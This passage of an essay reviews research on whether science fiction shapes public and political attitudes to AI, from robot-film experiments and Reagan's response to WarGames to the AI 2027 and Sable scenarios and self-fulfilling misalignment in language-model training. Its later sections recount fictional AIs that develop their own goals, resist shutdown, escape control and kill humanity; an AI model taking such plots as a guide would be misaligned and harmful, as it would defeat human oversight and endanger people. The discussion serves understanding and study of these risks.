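The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young ran an experiment that reminded people of science fiction before asking their opinions about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and people who want to develop the weapons accuse the campaign of using films to frighten the public. Both sides assumed that the films influenced public opinion, but hardly anyone had tested this.

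Young and Carpenter describe the results on Good Authority, a political science site for general readers. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and series they had seen from a list that included several with killer robots, and what they thought of autonomous weapons. Half answered the film questions first, so they had the films in mind when they were asked about the weapons. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed the answers.

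Neither the reminder nor the name made a significant difference overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and even more opposed if they were asked the film questions first. The title of the 2018 journal article includes both the question of whether science fiction influences political fact and the answer "Yes and No".

The evidence that science fiction changes beliefs is weak. People chose how much of it to watch, so the heavy viewers may have differed from everyone else in other ways. The effect of the reminder on them is better evidence because the researchers controlled the order of the questions. But it appeared only among the most devoted fans, and researchers who look at several groups will sometimes find an effect in one of them by chance.

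The experiment found no effect from the reminder, but it could have missed a smaller one, because with about 500 people in each half, chance alone can produce a gap of around six percentage points. Many people may also not need the reminder, since someone who reads about a machine that decides whom to kill may well think of *The Terminator* unprompted.

When the researchers asked people to explain their fears in their own words, only a few mentioned science fiction. Carpenter reported in a blog post that the "killer robots" label did not change support for a ban either, and concluded that campaigners were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it". Carpenter is probably right about the label, though people often misjudge where their opinions came from.

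### Meeting the robot in a story first

Stories can also make people warm to a machine. Robots that look almost human tend to unsettle people. In *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots*, Mara and Appel (2015) describe an experiment that tested whether a story would reduce this unease with Telenoid, a puppet-sized android that relays a human operator's voice.

Researchers randomly divided 75 visitors to a museum in Linz, Austria, into three groups. One group read a one-page science fiction story in which a robot called Telenoid helps two people talk to each other, another read a one-page leaflet about the robot, and the third read nothing. Each visitor then sat on a sofa with Telenoid on their lap and chatted with it for five minutes. The employee who operated the robot did not know what each visitor had read. Those who had read the story found Telenoid less eerie than the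 other two groups did.

In *Tell Me Your Story, Robot*, Mara, Appel and colleagues report two other measures, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The story's readers rated the robot's usefulness at 5.24 on average, compared with 4.50 for the leaflet's readers and 3.92 for people who had read nothing. Their willingness to have one at home averaged 3.95, compared with 2.74 for the leaflet's readers and 2.94 for those who had read nothing. That is still slightly below the middle of the scale, so the story made its readers less reluctant but not keen. Each group had only about 25 people, who answered straight after meeting the robot.

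*Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, reports a harder test than giving people a one-page story about a robot they are about to meet. The researchers used a whole film and checked its effect two weeks later. They randomly assigned students to watch either *Robot & Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief befriends the robot that looks after him, or *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), a comedy about a man who says he can travel in time. The final sample was 56 people with an average age of 21.

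The students who saw *Robot & Frank* had a much clearer idea of what a care robot could do. They scored a full point higher on a five-point scale, and the gap was still 0.97 points about 16 days later. But they were hardly any more willing to use one. The difference was 0.16 points right after the film and 0.12 at the follow-up, neither of them statistically significant. With so few students, the true effect right after the film could plausibly have been anything from a fall of about a third of a point to a rise of about two-thirds.

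Appel and colleagues emphasise an indirect effect, in which the film gave people a clearer idea of robots, people with a clearer idea felt more connected to robots, and people who felt more connected were more willing to use them. Only the first link comes from random assignment. The other two are correlations, and people who already liked the idea of a robot carer may just as easily have felt more connected to it for that reason.

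The film showed a likeable robot, and Appel and colleagues say that a story in which technology punishes human arrogance might well have the opposite effect. They also cite experiments by the psychologist David Rapp and others, in which readers used information from stories to answer questions about the real world, but did so less when the story was a fantasy than when it was set in ordinary life. If the same is true of films, a film about a time-travelling robot may influence people's beliefs about real machines less than a realistic drama would.

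Sundar, Waddell and Jung (2016), in *The Hollywood robot syndrome*, surveyed 379 older adults about films they remembered instead of showing them a new one. Those who recalled more film robots were less anxious about real ones. Mental Floss' *Movies May Ease Fear of Robots, Study Finds* reports that participants could list up to three films, and that *The Terminator* and *WALL-E* were among the most common answers. According to Waddell, the character of the robots made no difference.

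The survey is evidence against the idea that each additional film robot makes people more afraid. It doesn't show that *The Terminator* calms people down, because people who are comfortable with technology may watch more films about robots and remember them better.

Another survey, *Great Expectations?*, measured memories in more detail by listing 16 films and series and asking people to rate the robots they remembered from negative to positive. People who remembered more robots they saw as negative were more likely to expect real robots to become a threat. This fits the common suspicion that films make people fear robots, but people who already fear robots may also judge fictional ones more harshly.

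### Warnings about AI itself

Friendly robots and autonomous weapons are quite different from an AI takeover. Researchers have rarely shown people a film about a takeover and then measured their beliefs, but a few have tested whether vivid forecasts and arguments change them.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers. Each read one of four short passages, chosen at random. The most story-like was from *Situational Awareness*, a dramatic forecast of near-term superintelligence by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Two others were warnings by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy. The fourth, used for comparison, was a *Wired* article that did not mention existential risk.

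Before and after reading, the experts rated nine statements, including the claim that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. They became slightly more concerned, but not by enough to rule out chance. One expert complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, so Field could have detected only a large effect.

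An audience at Harvard University was easier to persuade. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk there based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. The event lasted about an hour.

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people did not change their estimate, while 29 raised it and six lowered it.

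These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and most of them were already worried. The survey had no comparison group and no follow-up, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. Even though it was anonymous, some people may also have raised their answers because they could tell what he hoped to hear.

The size of the change depended on what people already knew. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by an average of 12 points, while those who had heard a great deal raised theirs by three. The ten self-described experts lowered theirs by an average of four, although only two of them changed their answers.

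Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, found a similar pattern in larger, randomised experiments about other dangers. They built a system in which people spend about six minutes writing a story about their own future with an AI's help. In one experiment, with 1,007 Americans, the story was about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut funding for training. In another, with 894 people, it was about hackers attacking the satellites that everyday life depends on. Others in each experiment read an expert's story on the same subject, or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

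Writing a personal story made both dangers feel closer than reading the expert's story did, by similar amounts (0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers are spread). But support for action rose by only 0.16 standard deviations for science funding, compared with 0.54 for satellite security.

If opinions follow a bell curve, half of the people who read the expert's story are above their group's midpoint. An increase of 0.54 standard deviations would put about 71% of the people who wrote their own story above that point, while an increase of 0.16 would put about 56% above it.

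A story can make a danger feel much closer while barely changing what people want done about it. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected opinions on satellites to change more than opinions on science funding, because science funding divides Americans along political lines. The change in opinion on science funding came almost entirely from people who knew little about the subject.

Young and Carpenter found the reverse. Their reminder affected only people who had seen a lot of science fiction. The two results are compatible, because a reminder works only on people who have something to remember, while a new story or argument adds most when people haven't heard it before. Someone who has known the plot of *The Terminator* since childhood is familiar with the idea of hostile machines but new to the technical argument about AI, so a good lecture would probably change that person's mind more than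 another film.

### Whether one fear crowds out another

Agar and Vilaça worried that fear of Skynet would use up concern that people need for other dangers. The best test of this so far is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

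Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups read five news headlines, each with a few opening lines. One set was about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the sets would differ in content but not in tone. The experiments used news stories, so they did not test the effect of fiction.

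The headlines about existential risk made people more worried about it. They raised the average rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, on a scale from 1 to 5, by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one step while the rest stay where they were.

Hoes and Gilardi also measured how the same headlines affected ratings of AI's immediate harms. If existential risk distracts people from those harms, the ratings should fall.

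| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Most of the ratings went up slightly. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. They therefore used a stricter standard, and only the rise of 0.18 in the first experiment met it.

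The drop of 0.42 is the only sign of distraction, and it narrowly missed the stricter standard. A similar drop in the third experiment, which had more participants, would have been a serious problem for their conclusion, but the rating rose slightly.

Participants also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, reached a similar view after testing messages on 1,063 people. They work for organisations that want the public to pressure governments over AI, and they advise campaigners to talk about jobs, relationships and mental health rather than extinction.

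Reading about extinction does not seem to make people care less about the harms AI is already doing, at least in the short term. This is evidence against the finite pool of worry, but not a full test of it, because people can rate every danger on a list nine out of ten, while a minister with one bill to draft or a charity with a fixed budget has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as if they were people, notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

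*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that attention to the immediate harms of AI has not fallen as talk of extinction has spread, and in some cases has grown. This is reassuring, but it cannot show how much attention those harms would have received without that talk.

The two worries in the experiments were also both about AI. Someone who reads that AI could kill everybody may come to distrust it in general, and then worry more about biased software. This idea is the title of a forum post about the experiments, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. Agar and Vilaça, however, were comparing Skynet with climate change, and fear of AI could crowd out worry about the climate even if all the worries about AI rise together.

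The forum post accepts the result but objects that Hoes, when announcing it, called existential risk "sci-fi doom". The objection is fair, because the participants read imitation news reports. A film might frighten people more than five headlines, or they might dismiss it more easily.

### Films about nuclear war and climate change

Researchers have studied films about other dangers more than films about AI. On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film in which Soviet missiles destroy Kansas City and the survivors in a nearby town slowly die of radiation sickness. Almost no drama about AI has reached so many people in one evening.

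William Adams, a political scientist at George Washington University, and his colleagues surveyed Americans just before and just after the broadcast. They found hardly any change in opinions about nuclear weapons. One likely reason is that nearly everyone already thought a nuclear war would be horrific, so they had little to learn from the film. The network had also publicised it for weeks, so people may already have reacted to the idea of it before the first survey. Straight after the film, the network broadcast a debate among well-known politicians and scientists, which could have pushed opinions in different directions.

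*The Day After Tomorrow*, the 2004 film about a sudden ice age, seems to have had more effect on its viewers. Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies public opinion on climate change, surveyed 529 American adults a few weeks after it opened. Of those who had seen it, 83% were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of those who had not. About half the viewers said the film had made them more worried, and most of the others said it had made no difference.

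Viewers had chosen to buy a ticket, so some of the 11-point gap probably existed before they saw the film. Even if the film caused all of it, the national figure would have risen by only about one point, because about one adult in ten saw the film in the cinema.

In Britain, Thomas Lowe and colleagues questioned filmgoers before and after they watched *The Day After Tomorrow*. Afterwards, viewers were more concerned about climate change and other environmental risks. This is another small piece of evidence against the idea that people have a finite pool of worry, because worry about one danger spread to related ones. But viewers also became less likely to believe that climate change would cause extreme events. They had trouble telling which parts of the film were science, and some apparently concluded that the whole thing was exaggerated.

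Piper feared that *The Terminator* had done this to AI. A film can make an audience both more anxious about a subject and more sceptical of the particular disaster it shows, so a survey that measured only one of these effects would make the film look like a success or a failure, depending on which it measured. Lowe and colleagues described the change in attitudes as short-term, and neither they nor Leiserowitz could say whether it lasted for years.

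### Whether lawmakers should correct for films

Some critics of AI regulation want politicians to take Hollywood's influence into account. An article in an American law journal points out that science fiction has for decades shown computers, robots and androids killing people. Drawing on social science, it argues that these stories encourage audiences to see AI negatively. It concludes that lawmakers should consider this distortion before they pause AI development or create an agency to license it.

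It is plausible that these stories change what audiences believe about AI, but the evidence is limited. Surveys have linked science fiction viewing with attitudes to several technologies, including AI, but they cannot show which came first. Experiments by Mara, Appel and their colleagues found that stories with friendly robots can change how people see a machine, so stories with hostile robots might well make people more wary. But when Young and Carpenter tested reminders of hostile robots on the general public, they found no overall effect. Even *The Day After*, a far more realistic film than *The Terminator*, barely changed opinions about nuclear weapons.

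The inference from effects on audiences to effects on lawmakers is even weaker. Many of the people who called for a pause were AI researchers, and the researchers in Field's experiment hardly reacted to a dramatic forecast. As with Agar and Vilaça's argument, evidence that films had made the public more afraid would not show that the public was now too afraid.

The law article also warns that a temporary pause could be hard to lift because people tend to stick with the way things are. The same tendency makes a pause hard to introduce. If lawmakers are to correct for psychological biases, they should correct for those on both sides.

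### One film after a lifetime of them

These experiments measure the effect of one more story on people who already know many. If each new story changes beliefs less than the one before, the experiments could miss nearly all of the stories' combined effect.

An experiment can miss the effect of films about hostile machines if its participants have already seen many of them. Suppose the first such film makes a person 10 percentage points more likely to fear AI, and each later film adds half as much as the one before. Ten films add almost 20 points in total, and an eleventh adds about 0.01. A researcher who showed the eleventh film to people who had seen the first ten would report that films have no effect.

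An experiment can also overstate the lasting effect of films. Suppose that every film adds 10 points, however many a person has seen, but that the effect halves each week. A researcher who surveys people as they leave the cinema will find the full 10 points. Eight weeks later only 0.04 points are left, so the films would explain almost none of the fear people feel in ordinary life.

The little evidence on how long these effects last does not settle which example is closer to the truth. The clearer idea of robots that students got from *Robot & Frank* lasted at least two weeks. In an earlier experiment on false claims in an ordinary short story, Appel and the psychologist Tobias Richter found that readers believed the claims more strongly after two weeks than they had at first. One explanation is that people remember what they read but forget that it came from fiction. Neither experiment lasted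 long enough to show how a film affects the beliefs of someone who saw it at 14 and still thinks of it at 50.

Researchers are also limited in which films they can test because so few people don't know these stories. Appel and colleagues dropped six students who had seen or heard of either film, which was practical because both films were obscure. If they had applied the same rule to *The Terminator*, they would have had almost nobody to study. All 379 older adults in the survey by Sundar and colleagues could name at least one film with a robot in it.

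## Politicians and AI builders who took the stories seriously

Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. In the film, a teenager hacks into the computer of NORAD, the command that guards North America against missile attack, and nearly starts a nuclear war. Kaplan (2016), in *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, traced what Reagan did next, using interviews and papers from his presidential library.

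The following Wednesday, Reagan met his national security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss arms talks with the Soviet Union. He put down his notes and asked whether anyone had seen the film. Nobody had, so he told them the plot. Then he asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether somebody could really break into the government's most sensitive computers. A week later Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think." Fifteen months after that, Reagan signed a classified directive, NSDD-145. Cold War Daily's *NSDD-145* (2016) quotes the directive's call for "a comprehensive and coordinated approach" to protecting the government's communications and computers.

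Vessey could answer quickly because a few experts had been worried for years. Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, had warned in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could get into a shared network and move around inside it. Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who found Vessey's answer and became the main author of the directive, knew that American spies had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and he expected both countries to do the same to the United States.

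Latham was also a friend of Ware, who had advised the film's writers. The writers had worried that their plot was impossible because they assumed the military kept its computers off the public telephone lines. Ware told them that some officers liked to work from home at weekends and left a connection open. Government officials had ignored Ware's warning for 16 years before it reached the president through the film. The government would probably have adopted a computer security policy eventually, but there is good reason to think the film brought it forward.

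Reagan's question was about the hacker, though. The film also has a military computer that can't tell a game from a war, but nothing in Kaplan's account suggests that this bothered Reagan, and the directive protects computers from people. So although this is the best-documented case of a film about AI changing American policy, fear of AI was not the reason for the change.

According to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018), lawmakers also watched clips of the film at hearings on an anti-hacking law that later grew into the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But Congress overrode Reagan's directive because it put the National Security Agency in charge of protecting private computers as well as the government's, and the law barred the agency from spying on Americans.

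Reagan was unusually open to science fiction. New America describes his plan for a missile shield in space, which critics nicknamed "Star Wars", as arguably science fiction's largest effect on policy. The novelists Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle led a council of writers and aerospace experts that sent him reports on space, and he used some of their wording in the speech that announced the plan. This was ordinary lobbying, even though its leaders were novelists. Two other novelists, Asimov and Clarke, thought the shield was technically impossible.

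In October 1983 Reagan saw the television film *The Day After* before its broadcast and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". The film hardly changed what the public thought about nuclear weapons. Four years later Reagan signed a treaty with the Soviet Union to scrap a whole class of missiles, but by then Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in Moscow, and that explains the treaty much better than the film does.

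### Biden and the Entity

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required the leading developers to share safety test results with the government, and officials to write guidance on labelling AI-generated text, images and sound. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly*, report that one weekend at Camp David, Biden and his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, had watched the *Mission: Impossible* film in which the Entity sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Reed said that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

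Two days after the signing, Fortune (2023) wrote that the film had "helped inspire" the order. Reed had not gone that far, and his remark implies that Biden was already worried before he saw it. The dates support Reed, since Biden met campaigners in San Francisco to discuss AI in June 2023 and the film reached cinemas in July. Biden's science advisers and his cabinet each met twice on the subject.

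Boak and O'Brien explain the part of the order about labels more convincingly. Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard software imitate a person's voice from a three-second recording. He worried that criminals would call elderly people in the voice of a relative. The Entity also forges voices, so the film may have made the danger more vivid, but Biden had already been shown real examples.

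Three days later the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, interviewed Elon Musk onstage in London. Skynet came up in their conversation, and it was useful to both men because everybody in the room knew what it was. Sunak had just hosted an international summit on AI safety, which he had announced in June. The conversation is not evidence that *The Terminator* caused the summit.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, raised the same fear that September without citing a film. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) report that her speech to the European Parliament repeated the warning about "the risk of extinction from AI" that researchers and executives had signed in May. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised that statement, also helped to draft a Californian bill that would have made safety tests compulsory. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In both cases the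 documented influence is a warning from experts. Some of those experts had no doubt seen *The Terminator*, but nobody has traced an influence from the film through them to the speech or the bill.

### Politicians who were afraid to sound silly

Politicians can also keep quiet about AI for fear of sounding like a film. In her 2017 memoir, quoted in Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets*, Hillary Clinton wrote that she came home "more alarmed" from every visit to Silicon Valley during her presidential campaign. She added that her staff "lived in fear that I'd start talking about 'the rise of the robots'" at a meeting in Iowa, and that afterwards she thought maybe she should have. Her alarm came from people in the industry, but the association with science fiction seems to have been a reason not to mention it.

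Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who dismissed the idea of an army of evil robots, has a master's degree in AI, so he knew the difference between the film plot and the research. But a voter who heard only his version would not learn that the forecast could come true without a robot army.

Cases like these show how a story could reach someone with power, but not how often this happens. Reagan watched hundreds of films as president, and *WarGames* is remembered in this connection because a directive followed. No archive records the times a head of government watched a film about a rogue machine and did nothing about it. Journalists also prefer anecdotes about films to anecdotes about cabinet meetings, which inflates the number of known cases. However, an official who took an idea from a film might not admit it or even remember it, which reduces the number.

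### What AI researchers read

Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard studied the influence of stories more systematically. For *What AI researchers read*, they interviewed 20 AI researchers in Britain about the books they read for pleasure. They found that literature played a part in six areas, including career choice, thinking about ethics, and explaining research to the public.

Few of the examples involve a story that set a research goal. *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* (Dillon, 2022) describes a researcher in network technology whose team read William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* when it came out. The team already had its ideas, but the book made them want a cooler interface. Another researcher found that reading Agatha Christie helped her understand human behaviour, which was useful for her work on machines that respond to emotion. The clearest influence was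 on a specialist in cognitive robotics who read Asimov and wanted to become a real Susan Calvin.

Science fiction also helps researchers recognise one another. One large British AI centre named two common rooms after Asimov and Iain M. Banks, and a researcher there took this as a hint that she should read them. Researchers mentioned *The Terminator* mostly as something they had to deal with when talking to outsiders, often to explain that their work was nothing like it.

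Dillon thinks claims of direct influence are rarely as clear as they sound. Arthur C. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a letter to a technical magazine in 1945, not in a story, as people often say. One of his stories, about a lift into space, did inspire Marvin Minsky, who spent six months with other scientists trying and failing to design one.

This pilot study relied on what 20 people remembered about their own reading. It also had no comparison group, such as some of the many people who read Asimov as children and went into unrelated careers.

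### Founders and their favourite novels

The people who run the companies openly name their favourite books. Nautilus lists Robert Heinlein's *Stranger in a Strange Land* as a favourite of Bill Gates and Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash* as a favourite of Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google. Musk named three of SpaceX's rocket-landing platforms after spaceships in Banks's *Culture* novels. Sam Altman posted the single word "her" on the day in May 2024 when OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that talked in a warm, flirtatious voice.

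The novelist Charles Stross thinks these people have mistaken dystopian novels for instruction manuals. In a 2023 essay quoted in *Building Worlds Through Better Reading (with Reo Eveleth)* (2025), an episode of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, he blames science fiction for Musk's plan to colonise Mars and for the $10 billion that Mark Zuckerberg spent on a virtual world, the "metaverse", whose name comes from *Snow Crash*. Stross also argues against trusting novelists as guides to the future, because they earn a living by recycling what earlier novelists wrote, as readers expect.

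Some of his examples are better than others. Jeff Bezos wants to build enormous habitats in orbit, but the 1970s plans he prefers came from a physicist, Gerard O'Neill, who presented them as engineering. The metaverse is a stronger example because its name comes from one book, although a company can also borrow a name for a project it would have started anyway.

The parts of a story that someone ignores can help show whether it set their goal. Big Think quotes Musk calling himself "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks", then points out that Banks's utopia has no place for billionaires, except in the most backward corners of the galaxy. Altman's chosen film, *Her*, ends with Samantha leaving her owner, a part of the story that OpenAI did not advertise. Both men seem to have taken from the story what suited a plan they already had. Engineers are not unusual in this,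 since people do it with every kind of book.

The journalist Reo Eveleth, the guest on Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, doubts that the founders are trying to make particular novels real. Eveleth suspects they were influenced more by stories in which bullied, brilliant boys turn out to deserve to be in charge. This would explain why a rich man can read a novel about the evils of rich men and identify with the hero. It is a guess about other people's minds, but it would also explain why better books might not help. Peter Thiel, an early investor in several AI companies, for example, loves *The Lord of the Rings*, which is about the corrupting effect of power. Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical on AI also refers to Tolkien, which Gizmodo took as a dig at the technology industry.

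Fiction, then, seems to have given the founders words more than goals. There is better evidence that it brings people into the field, as Asimov did for the roboticist and Vinge did for Yudkowsky. Even if this effect is strong, it does not determine what people do once they arrive, since Yudkowsky first tried to build the machine he later warned against.

### A forecast in the form of a story

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, which it deliberately wrote as a story. *AI 2027* describes, month by month, how an invented American company called OpenBrain builds AI systems that take over the company's research. China steals one of the systems, which intensifies the race between the two countries. By September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and has goals of its own.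 Somebody leaks the warning signs to the press, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

The story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee keeps racing, Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's interests, and AI systems kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months, switches to a safer design and, with a good deal of luck, keeps control.

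Eli Lifland, one of the writers, explains why they wrote a scenario in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview. He says people kept warning that AI might take over, but they didn't work out what would happen along the way. A scenario gives critics something specific to disagree with, and readers are more likely to finish it and feel that the danger is real. The group ran about 25 war games and took comments from more than 100 people, and then the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more gripping.

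In jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo answers people who call his group's scenario science fiction by saying that most fiction is "dangerous to learn from" because its writers aren't trying to represent reality correctly, whereas his group was. He also found that writing in order, one period at a time, helped him notice possibilities he would have missed. During one war game, a player asked the AIs to invent a reliable lie detector. Governments could use it to check whether rivals were keeping to a treaty, and a president could use it to test whether his staff were loyal, which in the game led to a coup.

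Good intentions do not remove Yudkowsky's objection that a story has to commit to one outcome. Lifland describes a version of the problem. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. In any single month the best guess is that nothing will, so a writer who always follows the best guess will produce three uneventful years. But the chance of 36 uneventful months in a row is only

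0.97³⁶ ≈ 33%.

The writer therefore has to include some surprises, each of them unlikely. Lifland says the group gave the goals it chose for its AI perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. He also puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everybody at less than 50%, because keeping some people alive would take so few of its resources. So more people die in the darker ending than he thinks likely after a takeover.

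Agent-4 differs from Skynet mainly in how it comes to want things and how it gets power. Its goals come from training, not from a sudden awakening. The training rewards success at difficult tasks much more than honesty, and Agent-4 ends up treating rules roughly as an ambitious chief executive treats regulations. It cares about human preferences about as much as most people care about those of insects. Like Skynet, it wants to avoid being shut down. But Skynet launches its missiles within weeks, while the AIs in Agent-4's story spend two years making themselves useful, and people willingly hand them the government and the factories. They attack only when robots can run everything without human help.

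The racing ending has all four parts of the Implacable Other plot, but the timing differs because the committee could still have stopped Agent-4 until late 2027. After that, neither bargaining nor force would work, and most people in the story don't notice that anything has changed.

### Who read it, and what they did with it

The story reached JD Vance, the American vice-president, within weeks. He told the columnist Ross Douthat in a May 2025 interview that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the government could call a halt if AI seemed to be getting out of control, adding that he did not mean "the ultimate Skynet scenario". Vance was unsure, and worried that China would carry on if America paused.

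He may simply have found his existing view in *AI 2027*, rather than become more afraid of China because of it. That February, two months before it appeared, he had told a summit in Paris that heavy regulation could cripple the industry. Kokotajlo fears that AI companies will also use the story to support what they already think, by quoting the race with China to investors and using it to excuse cutting corners on safety. He argues in his defence that they would find some other excuse if he had written nothing.

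Other readers cared more about whether the story was a good forecast. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio recommended it as a way to notice important questions. The critics Jessica Dai and Saffron Huang argued that it hides how much people can do to change the outcome. Their criticism is partly unfair, because the story's outcome depends on a vote. But only a handful of officials and executives can vote, and a march of ten thousand people against AI in Washington makes no difference.

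The blogger titotal found faults in the model behind the dates. Lifland accepted some of them and corrected the model. He also regrets that the title made people fix on 2027, which the group thought was the most likely year but not the year by which the odds were even. In the AXRP interview, he said that Kokotajlo's even-odds date for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything had moved from 2028 to 2030. His own was about 2035, though he thought recent progress might bring it forward. When the story came out, Kokotajlo already thought it at least as likely as not that such AI would not exist by New Year's Day 2028, though readers who remember only the title will take that outcome to mean the forecast failed.

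The group had hoped others would respond with their own scenarios and offered prizes for the best. It received about 15 entries, and Kokotajlo thought most were poor.

### Sable

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also put a story in the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. An invented company, Galvanic, builds an AI called Sable, which escapes the company's control and, as The Spectator's *The end is nigh* recounts, kills off humanity with an engineered form of cancer. Sable does not hate people, which fits the book's premise, set out in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, that a superintelligent AI would almost certainly want something that destroys us as a side effect.

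*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a story about an AI called Sable because, according to the *Resources for Part II* page on the book's website, "Stories can be compelling in ways that dry reason cannot." The page also says firmly that the scenario is not a prediction. Yudkowsky had spent years telling people not to generalise from fictional evidence, and a reader who came to fear AI because of what Sable does would be making that mistake.

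He and Soares answer that the details don't matter because every route leads to the same outcome. Someone playing a chess champion can expect to lose without knowing which moves will beat them, and describing one possible game would only illustrate the point. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that the arguments in the first part of the book "ultimately carry the case". The answer is consistent, but it means that the story is there to persuade. Whether Sable's plan is believable doesn't settle whether the book is right.

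Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes the book for offering "vague theoretical arguments, illustrated through lengthy parables and analogies" and no testable theory. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, has an interest in the answer, but its complaint about testing is reasonable. The chess comparison works only if the machine is that much stronger than us and is playing against us, and stories can't establish either. Kraus (2025) reviewed the book for a site read by national security lawyers and gave his conclusion in the title, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

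The video series AI in Context has since turned the story into a 40-minute film that also covers the book's main arguments. It published a list of its changes, *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book, for example, Sable thinks in strings of numbers that people cannot read, and the pandemic comes in several waves. The film-makers simplified the plot to save time and changed some of Sable's abilities to make it more like the AI systems their viewers already use.

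## AI models trained on stories about rogue AI

Until recently, a story about a rogue machine could affect AI only through the people who read or watched it. But the language models behind today's chatbots learn from huge collections of text, which include the plots of *2001* and *The Terminator*, arguments about those films, and essays warning that something similar could really happen. A model playing the part of an AI may therefore do what AIs usually do in that text. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, after AI researcher Alex Turner's post *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025).

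### How a plot could become behaviour

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how this could happen. In the first stage of training, a model sees the beginning of a document and learns to predict what comes next. To continue a story about two colleagues who want the same job, it has to keep track of what each wants. In this way, it learns to imitate many characters, including real and fictional people and machines.

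The developers then give the model a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the model writes the Assistant's lines, much as a novelist writes a character's. Further training, called post-training, rewards helpful and honest answers, which makes some versions of the character more likely than others. The model learns early on that the Assistant is an AI. Where post-training offers no example, the model may rely on descriptions of other AIs in its earlier training text.

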